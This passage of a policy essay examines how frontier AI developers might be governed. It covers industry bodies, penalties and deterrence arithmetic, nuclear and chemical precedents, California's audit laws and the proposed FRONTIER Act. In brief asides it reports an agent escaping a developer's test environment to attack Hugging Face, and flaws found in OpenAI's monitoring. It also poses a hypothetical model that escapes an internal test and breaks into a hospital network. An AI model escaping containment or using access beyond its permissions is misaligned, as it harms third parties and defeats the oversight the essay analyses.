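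Most specialists also seem to want guidance. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether companies that coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in advice from the agencies. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that even a safety exception made by the agencies would be dangerous, because other industries would soon ask for exceptions for other good causes.

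The most practical tool is the Justice Department's existing business review process. A company describes a planned collaboration, and the department responds with a letter stating whether it currently intends to sue. The founders of the Standards Authority could submit their draft charter, their rules for choosing tests and their appeals procedure before they launch. It would be better to leave any slowdown clause out of that request, since it could delay an answer on everything else.

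A favorable letter would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, although a court might give it some weight. The consumers in *Buist* could have sued even if the department had approved every conversation between the companies. Only Congress can remove the risk of such suits, by exempting the companies or by ordering them to pause when a model crosses a defined threshold. Felstead considers an order to pause the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors. But he thinks it is the least likely solution in the near term.

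## Sanctions and the backing of the state

A company may break an industry body's rules because it expects to gain more than it will lose. How much it can lose depends on which penalties the body can impose and whether the company can escape them by leaving.

### What a private body can do to a member

Suppose a member skips a required safety test to release its model three months early, and an auditor finds out. The mildest response is a private warning, which gives the company a chance to run the test but carries no penalty if it refuses.

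A published finding is more serious, because customers, insurers and legislators can act on it, and the company cannot undo it by resigning. That makes publication the most useful penalty a voluntary body has. But the body can publish confidential information only if its members have agreed to this in advance, and the company can dispute the finding in terms that few readers can judge.

An industry body that certifies models can withdraw a model's certificate. A hospital whose contracts require certified software would then have to find another supplier, but most people choosing a chatbot would not notice.

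The membership agreement can also provide for fines. A large fine may be unenforceable, because American courts generally enforce damages agreed in a contract only if they are a reasonable estimate of the harm, and refuse sums meant to punish. That harm is very hard to estimate when a company skips a test and no accident follows. A small fine is easier to defend, but the company may choose to pay it and release early.

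Expulsion, seemingly the harshest sanction, ends the body's access to the company whose conduct worries it most. If the Frontier Model Forum expelled a member, that company would presumably stop receiving the other members' reports of jailbreaks, which would make its products less safe for users. The body would also lose the company's fees.

A member's freedom to leave limits all of these penalties. A company that faces a fine can pay it or resign, and will choose whichever costs less. If membership is worth $30 million to it, it will resign whether the fine is $50 million or $100 million. Founders could require a notice period during which the rules still apply, or a deposit that the body returns only after it has closed any pending case. With a deposit, the company would have to sue to get its money back, instead of the body having to sue to collect. Neither the Forum nor the planners of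 the Standards Authority have published any such terms.

### How large a penalty has to be

A company that weighs only costs and benefits will obey a rule if

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from the breach.

In the earlier example of sampled training runs, the chance of detection was about 36%. At that rate, the loss if caught must exceed the gain divided by 0.36, or about 2.8 times the gain, to deter a violation. If a three-month head start is worth $100 million, the company must expect to lose roughly $280 million if caught.

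Better inspection lowers the necessary loss, to only 1.3 times the gain at a 76% chance of detection. A voluntary body that cannot impose large penalties should therefore spend its money on finding breaches, provided it then punishes them. If auditors detect 36% of breaches but a board of fellow members punishes only half of those, the chance of punishment is 18%, and the necessary loss doubles to 5.6 times the gain.

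The condition is stricter because members can leave. Apart from damage to its reputation, a company can lose no more than its membership is worth, so in this example membership would have to be worth about $280 million to it. It is hard to see what the Forum now offers that is worth that much.

Real companies are less calculating than this. Some executives would keep a safety promise even if it lost the company money, and engineers may refuse to work on a release they consider reckless. The formula also doesn't cover breaches a company doesn't know about, such as the flaws METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring. Heavy penalties for unknown faults might lead a company to search harder for them or to avoid looking.

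### Chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a self-regulation program called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, but in its early years the program had no outside verification and no explicit sanctions.

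Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies, a minority of which took part. Federal law required these facilities to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's total with what they would expect from a facility of the same size and line of business. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

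The industry as a whole became cleaner during those years, but King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. Some of their estimates suggested that members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join. One explanation is that they wanted to benefit from the program's reputation and could do so without making the improvements it called for.

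Companies in this study chose whether to join, so those that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. Emissions were also only one of the program's concerns. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found fewer accidents at members' plants than at comparable plants of non-members. Both results may be right, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. Self-regulation without sanctions may work better where a company already has its own reasons to be careful. In AI, the theft of a model is a loss to its developer, but when a customer uses a model to defraud people, the victims bear most of the loss.

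Nuclear power is the more encouraging case. The companies that run American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and all of them belong to it. A team of institute staff and experienced people from other plants inspects each plant about every two years and rates it from 1 (best) to 5.

The institute keeps the ratings from the public but presents them at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to sit among peers who know the result. The companies' mutual insurer also gets the ratings and considers them when setting premiums.

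The institute also has a public regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine an operator or shut a plant. In 1987 it shut Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. As Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the institute had criticized the plant for years, but the plant hadn't changed enough. After the shutdown, the institute's harsh judgment of the company's recovery plan went to the board, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant.

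American reactors ran at about 56% of their capacity in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. This fits the view that operators became more competent, but the figures measure output, not safety. Nobody can separate the institute's effect from the regulator's, because every operator belonged to the institute and federal regulation became stricter in the same period.

AI differs from both industries in ways that make the nuclear industry's approach hard to copy. Most electric utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they lost few customers by helping each other and could often pass on the cost of safety. Frontier developers compete for the same buyers, and a developer delayed by a few months can lose its lead. A nuclear plant needs a licence and cannot move, but in most places a developer can release a model without a licence, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. King and Lenox could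 measure emissions because a law required companies to report them. No comparable public record exists of training runs or of agents exceeding their permissions.

Frontier developers, like nuclear operators, fear that one company's accident will lead to rules for all of them, as the Australian portal incident did. That fear may help bring them together, but the nuclear institute also had insurers and a regulator who could act on its findings. A government can provide similar backing for AI by licensing auditors, requiring audits, or rewarding companies that pass.

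### California's verifiers and auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside audits of AI, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organization" for auditors the state recognizes as competent to assess AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence.

The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for these verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. When drawing up the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include both engineers from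 competing AI companies and safety experts.

SB 813 states that no company has to hire a verifier to develop or operate a model in California. Its sanctions apply to verifiers, so a developer that fails an assessment faces no penalty under the law itself.

Earlier versions offered developers much more. According to CalMatters' account of the amendments, the first version to address AI let the state attorney general designate private bodies that would certify models and withdraw certificates. A developer sued for injury or property damage would have had a complete defense if its model had been certified at the time. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Legislators then dropped the protection entirely. They also dropped plans for a state commission. According to the California Assembly Committee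 on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written one set of minimum standards and another for systems that went well beyond them.

Only a sentence about evidence remains. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the jury a good audit, but the injured person can also show the jury a bad one, so a company that expects a bad result has a reason not to commission an audit.

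AB 1405 is stricter, though mainly for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator who tests whether a model deceives its users, without reference to any legal duty, would apparently not need to register.

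Auditors may not assess their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgment. They may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as their work on it ends. The state can remove an auditor from the register for a violation, after giving notice and a chance to correct it, and can refer the case to the attorney general.

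The audited company receives the full report, including a statement of what the auditor could not examine, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Auditors are not allowed to punish employees who report misconduct to the state, which gives the state one way to learn of a lenient audit.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, it argued that AI auditing lacked objective standards, so a register would give official standing to audits of uneven quality. Legislators moved the start from 2027 to 2029, which leaves more time to write standards. The enacted law directs auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. If the Standards Authority launches and writes the first ones, California's auditors may apply them, which would give a private standard some legal force without a legislative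 vote on its contents.

The state will also have to decide how much free help a verifier can accept from a developer and still be independent. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* notes that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether a verifier depends operationally on the company it assesses. Few outsiders could afford such an investigation without the company's help, so a strict reading of this provision might exclude the people best able to do the work. A public fund for computing costs would let the state apply the strict reading without excluding them.

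### Audits that companies cannot refuse

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits by law, so a developer it covers can't end them by leaving an industry body or letting a contract lapse. The developer may still be able to choose a friendly auditor, and the audit may test the wrong thing.

The most detailed federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is meant to address both problems. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

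The bill sets out two separate checks. The first applies to developers that, in the past three years, had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each year an outside auditor must check whether such a company follows its own published safety framework. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily, much as a weak control could pass under the White House Accord.

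The second check assesses whether the framework is good enough. It applies to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They must hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier also examines how the company uses models internally. It reports to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company can't soften a bad report before officials see it.

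A framework is adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This gives verifiers wide discretion. A verifier that expects the model to help cure cancer could accept risks that a more sceptical one would reject, and neither could prove the other wrong. The bill leaves minimum requirements for assessments to regulations, which would have to narrow this discretion.

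Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, developers that break the transparency and audit rules, including by not following their own frameworks, would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, adds that both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in could enforce the rules.

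These penalties are weaker than they sound, because at a 36% chance of detection a $1 million daily penalty has an expected cost of $360,000 a day. A company just over the $5 billion threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day, so a single breach that added 8% of revenue to its daily profit would cover the expected penalty. The deterrent would be somewhat stronger in practice, since one decision can involve several violations and a court can order the company to stop. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who defied the order could face up to ten years in prison. The prospect of prison may deter executives more than a fine their company can pay.

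### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

A government can also keep participation voluntary and reward companies that take part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposed a government commission that would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model could not sue the developer for the injury or damage.

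The protection does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from its own use of a model. If an agent escaped from a developer's test environment and attacked another company, as happened to Hugging Face, the victim could still sue. The private body can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks its standards, and the commission can revoke the private body's licence.

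Ball's plan makes loss of certification a heavier penalty, because the company also loses its legal protection. If courts would mostly rule for developers in misuse cases anyway, that protection is worth little and few companies will accept audits to get it. Ball also considers the present uncertainty about liability dangerous, because juries with no technical knowledge could set the first standards for frontier AI. He notes that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases.

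Ball justifies the protection by comparing AI with other basic technologies. Nobody sues the telephone company because a caller committed fraud. But a telephone company does not normally listen to calls, whereas a developer can monitor what many customers ask its model to do and refuse dangerous requests. Ball lists such monitoring among the safeguards he wants. Under his plan, a fraud victim would bear a loss that the developer might have stopped. He offers legislators milder versions, such as protection only below $500 million in damage, or a presumption of reasonable care. California tried that presumption in SB 813 before dropping it.

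The three schemes overlap because they draw on some of the same thinking. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the advocacy organization Fathom as the bill's source, and Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his framework. Fathom has also welcomed the FRONTIER Act. The similarity between the schemes is therefore not independent evidence that the idea works.

Much of that thinking comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their design, the government licenses competing private regulators, and each company must choose one but may switch. Ball kept the competition but made joining optional, so that the system would also have to compete with ordinary lawsuits. The change matters for safety because it lets a reckless developer decline to have a private regulator and risk lawsuits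 instead.

| | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act | Ball's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Enacted | In committee | Proposal |
| Whether developers must take part | No | Yes, above thresholds | No |
| Reward for passing | Evidence that may help in court | None specified beyond compliance | Protection from suits over users' misuse |
| Penalty for a developer | None in these two laws for failing an assessment | Up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking transparency and audit rules | Loss of protection |
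| Penalty for a verifier | Suspension or removal | Loss of licence | Loss of licence, which also ends its clients' protection |

### Private speed and public compulsion

Critics of self-regulation object that it binds only companies that choose to take part. Responsible Care suggests that it may bind even those companies only loosely. SB 813 and Ball's framework are open to the critics' objection because a developer can stay out of both.

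Supporters of private verification reply that government agencies are too slow. Ball points to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. The bureau had bipartisan support but still lacked money and used outdated computer systems. He also worries that doctors, lawyers and media companies might press a single regulator to restrict AI that competes with them, in the name of safety. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, wants competing verifiers because he says writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball is also a fellow, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute.

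They are probably right about the detailed tests, but their argument doesn't require participation to be voluntary. A law can require developers to accept checks and leave the methods to private specialists, as the FRONTIER Act would. The government then has fewer things it must do quickly, though it still needs enough experts to recognize a bad verifier.

Even under this arrangement, the government would wait more than two years after the bill became law for its first assessment if everyone used all the time allowed. Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules and would then have to review applications. Developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, and the first report could take another six months. An industry body could do useful work in the meantime and then put its methods forward to compete for a licence.

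### Whether competing verifiers would lower their standards

If developers can choose who checks them, verifiers may compete by being lenient, as Aidan Gomez's example of the credit rating agencies suggests.

Ball's safeguard is that when the commission revokes a verifier's licence, every developer that verifier certified loses legal protection. If companies A and B both choose a lenient verifier, and B's model causes a disaster that leads the commission to revoke the licence, A loses its protection too. A therefore has a reason to avoid that verifier from the start.

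Whether that reason is strong enough depends on the same arithmetic as before. Suppose a strict verifier's extra tests would cost A $100 million a year in delays, and A's legal protection is worth $400 million. A does better with the lenient verifier unless the yearly chance of revocation is above 25%. The chance is probably far lower if the commission acts only after major accidents and these are rare. A lenient verifier could go years without a catastrophe and so look as good as a strict one.

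Revoking a verifier's licence may also be too severe a punishment to use. If one verifier had certified most of the leading developers, revocation would immediately expose much of the industry to lawsuits, so officials would be tempted to issue only a warning. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt instrument, and argues that this will keep the commission from using it except for serious misconduct. But verifiers and their clients could expect the same restraint, and cut corners in ways they thought too minor to lead to revocation.

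The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence, even without an accident, when models the verifier had approved failed to achieve acceptable protection against catastrophic risk or when new technology had made its methods obsolete. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had ignored. This exception rewards honesty, but it also gives verifiers a reason to list every conceivable fault so that their reports cover whatever later goes wrong.

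A regulator could find lenient verifiers sooner by repeating a random sample of their assessments. It could also give several verifiers the same test model with a known dangerous ability and see which ones found it. These checks would raise the chance of catching a lenient verifier well before any accident, and would let officials start with small penalties, such as a temporary ban on taking new clients.

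## How charters, scope and powers are changed

A company that dislikes a rule can break it, leave, or try to get it changed. Changing it may not require amending the founding documents. A board with a broad charter can often do what it wants, and staff can rewrite the body's description of itself on its website. Pressure to change can also come from outside, when a legislature acts or members leave.

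### Formal amendments

The Forum has not published its amendment rules, but it is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law sets the default. Under that default, a majority of the whole board (four of the six directors) can amend the certificate of incorporation, unless the certificate also requires the members' approval.

Corporations do not file their bylaws with the state, so bylaws can change with much less publicity than the certificate. The public can learn of a change mainly from the annual tax return, where the organization reports whether it has made significant changes to its governing documents. If a return took as long to become public as the Forum's first one did, an amendment made in July 2024 would have been disclosed in February 2026, 19 months later.

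### New work under an old mandate

The Frontier Model Forum has changed a good deal since 2023 without announcing an amendment. Its four founders held every vote until Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, which reduced the founders' share to four votes in six. Two more admissions would reduce it to half. Admitting a company can therefore shift control as much as an amendment would, which gives existing members a reason to admit new ones slowly. The Forum listed the same six members in June 2025, and no company has publicly joined or left since.

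The Frontier Model Forum's workstreams, its standing programs on particular subjects, have also changed. In mid-2024 the Forum reported five: biology, cyberattacks, model security, safety evaluations, and safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for handling severe risks. The last followed from the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which every member had signed, promising governments that it would publish a framework before the Paris summit the following February.

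By June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's website listed four workstreams, down from five, with evaluations no longer listed separately. Work on evaluations continued, and the annual report later listed papers on evaluations under frameworks. By March 2026 the Forum had five workstreams again, having added one on nuclear and radiological threats.

The Frontier Model Forum did not need to widen its scope to take on nuclear work, because it already covered CBRN threats. A critic could still question the priority, since the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) says that nuclear materials and facilities already have physical barriers and mature security that substantially reduce AI-related risks, and that biology and cybersecurity lack these protections. The Forum's mandate is broad enough to leave that choice to the Forum. Outsiders will also find the nuclear work harder to judge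 than the rest, because the Forum promises in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* to release material only after experts have reviewed it for anything that might help an attacker.

Information sharing has grown in a similar way. In October 2023 the Forum was developing a process for developers to tell each other about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, and 17 months later its members signed their agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the original mandate as a mechanism "between industry, civil society, and government", but the agreement so far covers only the member companies. The Forum could include civil society and government without changing its mandate, although the members would presumably have to change their agreement.

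### Who controls the AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund has changed hands since it began. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* introduced it in October 2023, with more than $10 million. The money was for independent researchers at universities, research institutes and startups, mainly to develop new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The Forum also presented the fund as an important part of keeping its members' White House promise to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities.

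The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, was to administer the fund with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience. In mid-2024 the Frontier Model Forum still described the fund as "administered independently".

The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Forum awarded grants that November, bringing the total for the fund's two rounds to at least $9.2 million. By then, the Forum was calling it a $12 million fund. The rest of the money will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks.

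The fund needed a new manager because Meridian closed. An outside organization used to separate the companies from the researchers who test their models, but now the Forum, which those companies oversee, awards the grants. A researcher who hopes for another grant might soften a result that embarrasses the companies. There is no evidence that anyone has, and the second round covered subjects on which the companies could well look bad, such as biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. The annual report does not mention whether the advisory committee still exists after the move. Letting an outside panel make the final choice of grantees would restore most of the old separation at little cost.

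### Edits to the website

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's mission had four parts: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge, and supporting efforts to use AI on society's biggest challenges. By September 2026 the Forum listed only three mandates. It now mentions the fourth part only as a hope that safe AI systems can "meet society's most pressing needs", which doesn't commit it to any work.

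In mid-2024, the Forum's core mission was "to advance frontier AI safety". By September 2026, the mission covered "safety and security". Model security was already a workstream in 2024, so the new wording mostly reflected work the Forum was already doing.

In a smaller edit, the Frontier Model Forum removed "independent research" from its second aim. An earlier, undated version of its home page gave the aim as "Advance science and independent research". By September 2026 it was to "advance the science of frontier AI safety and security". A university could have cited the old wording to argue that the Forum should support work its member companies do not control. The new wording would also fit research done entirely inside those companies. However, the Forum still funds outside researchers, and it has not explained the edit, which may have been only stylistic.

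The Forum's September 2026 page no longer mentions an advisory board, only the operating board of company representatives. The founders promised an advisory board in July 2023 and again that October, when Reuters (2023) reported that it would be set up within months and would help guide the Forum's strategy. There is no public record that the Forum ever appointed the board, or of any members, meetings or advice. The Forum has not announced that it dropped the plan.

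None of these edits is alarming by itself, but the current page doesn't show that anything has changed, or when. An employee could maintain a dated list of changes with a few minutes' work, and the Forum would then have to say openly when it dropped a promise.

### Leaving in protest

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It had joined to influence how companies behave. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to support because its members included makers of the technology.

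The resignation drew attention to the complaint but gave the companies little reason to change. Access Now was not one of the Partnership's main funders, so the Partnership lost little beyond some credibility. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the further problem that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organization loses the people most likely to complain.

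Baidu, the Partnership's first Chinese member, also left in 2020. A large developer's departure is a different kind of loss for a body that wants common practices across the industry, because the developer's conduct is part of what the body hopes to influence.

A company that pays a large share of a body's fees has far more leverage than an advocacy group, so departures tend to put more pressure on the body to weaken its rules than to strengthen them.

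### How voluntary electricity standards became law

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began as a voluntary council and now enforces rules on the companies that run the power grid. American utilities set up the council in 1968, after a blackout in November 1965 cut off power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Its purpose was to coordinate how the utilities planned and operated their connected grids. It wrote operating policies but had to rely on peer pressure to get utilities to follow them.

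After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, expert panels concluded that voluntary compliance was no longer enough. The council itself asked for enforceable standards, but Congress debated the idea for years without passing a law.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not cut back. FirstEnergy's alarm system had also failed, so operators did not realize how serious the problem was, and the outage spread to about 50 million people. A joint US-Canadian task force found several violations of the council's policies, but the council had no power to fine the violators. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

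In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress authorized the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organization to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006. The organization had to be independent of the companies it regulated but give them a fair say in choosing its directors. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to address a problem, but NERC drafts the standards. The first 83 became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

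Enforceable standards came 39 years after the voluntary council was formed, but less than four years after the 2003 blackout. Congress could act fairly quickly once it wanted to, because a body with experienced engineers and written rules already existed. This is a good reason to start an industry body before the government is ready to back it.

NERC had submitted 107 standards. FERC approved 83 of them but ordered improvements to 56 of those, and it held back the other 24 for lack of information. Engineers who want to cooperate can work with a vague rule, but an inspector needs a precise one to prove a violation. If the founders of the Standards Authority hope that a government will later adopt their standards, as Hassabis proposed for his own standards body, they should make them precise enough to enforce from the start.

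The comparison has limits. Utilities on one grid are physically connected, so a mistake by one can black out its neighbors within minutes. None can easily disconnect to avoid a rule, while AI developers can leave a voluntary body whenever they like. Tree-trimming standards also stay useful for decades, but a test of an AI model may be obsolete within a year.

### What amendment clauses prevent

A supermajority requirement stops a narrow majority from dropping a rule as soon as it becomes expensive. It also makes rules harder to tighten. Founders can avoid this by setting two thresholds, for example half the votes to tighten a rule and three-quarters to loosen it. Someone then has to decide whether a proposal tightens or loosens the rule. A new test might be stricter than the old one on cyberattacks and more lenient on biology, and every company would have an interest in how the body classified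 it.

Independent directors could make that decision, and the charter could also require a majority of them to agree before the body loosens a rule or reduces its inspections. This would prevent the companies from weakening the rules on their own. It would work only if the independent directors have fixed terms, since otherwise the companies could replace those who refuse.

The amendment clause also has to be at least as hard to change as the rules it protects. Suppose dropping a rule takes three-quarters of the votes, but changing the amendment clause takes only half. A bare majority could then lower the three-quarters threshold and drop the rule.

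Public notice prevents members from changing a rule first and explaining it later. The Frontier Model Forum has used it for technical work. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments until 21 December 2026 on version 1.0 of a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. The Forum will review the comments with its members and publish an updated version, but it has not promised to publish the comments or explain why it rejected any. A charter's notice clause should require the body to publish the comments it receives and explain any rejections.

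A scheduled review keeps a rule from becoming outdated just because nobody put it on the agenda, but the board can still hold the review and change nothing. An expiry date is stronger, because the rule ends unless the members renew it. That suits emergency powers, which people tend to keep longer than they need. It is a poor choice for basic safety rules, since a member that wants to get rid of one only has to delay the renewal. The federal law on sharing cyber threat information will lapse in December 2026 if Congress runs out of time to renew it.

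A charter can include triggers, which require the board to act when a specific event occurs. For example, it might require a meeting within 72 hours if a member's model passes a set score on a test of autonomous hacking, or if a jailbreak gets the highest danger rating. This prevents a majority from avoiding an awkward subject. The Forum's method for rating jailbreaks could supply such a trigger. It combines scores for the capability a jailbreak adds, the range of capabilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. But the Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings. Until their ratings are consistent, a company that rated its own jailbreaks could score them just below the trigger without obviously cheating.

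### Widening the scope within days

Suppose an industry body tests its members' models only before public release, and its charter gives it no power over their internal tests. One Monday, company A reports that an unreleased model escaped from an internal test and broke into a hospital's network. The five other members are running similar tests. The table compares two ways to widen the body's scope, assuming each company runs two such tests a week.

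| | Fast board vote | Slow member vote |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Seven independent and six company directors | Six member companies |
| Notice | One day | 30 days, with public comment |
| Votes needed | 7 of 13 | 4 of 6 |
| New scope takes effect | Day 3 | Day 45 |
| Tests run before then | About 5 | About 77 |

The slow vote leaves many more tests unchecked, any of which could go wrong in the same way. It also gives companies six weeks to lobby while public alarm fades.

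The fast vote's weakness is that the directors would know very little about the cause. On day three, the board might halt every internal test at six companies because of a network setting that only A used, or write a rule about network settings when the fault was in how A trained the model.

A board vote to broaden the body's scope may not bind its members. A company that agreed just to pre-release tests has to accept the broader scope only if its membership agreement covers later changes, as the PyTorch Foundation's does for new policies. Founders have to settle this before an incident, because a company that has just had one will not want to sign a broader agreement.

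NERC has faced a similar conflict between speed and consent. Industry voters normally approve its standards, but if they keep rejecting one that FERC has ordered, NERC's independent board can override them. The board first used this power in 2024, for a standard on keeping solar and wind plants connected during grid disturbances. A voluntary body has no regulator's order to justify overriding its members, so it needs them to agree to an emergency procedure in advance.

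The procedure could let the board widen the scope for 90 days if most of the independent directors agree and the body publishes the text within a day. It would never let the board narrow the scope. The first measures should take little effort and make sense whatever the cause turns out to be, such as having an outsider confirm that a test system has no route to the internet. The members would vote by day 60, when they should have an investigator's report.

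Founders would also have to decide what happens if that vote is tied. They could have the wider scope end unless four of the six members vote to renew it, which would let three companies end it, or have it continue unless four vote to end it, which would let three companies keep it. Companies will probably insist on the first rule before they agree to join, and a voluntary body can't require much more of them than that. It can still publish how each member voted, so that a company that wants the checks to end has to say so in public.
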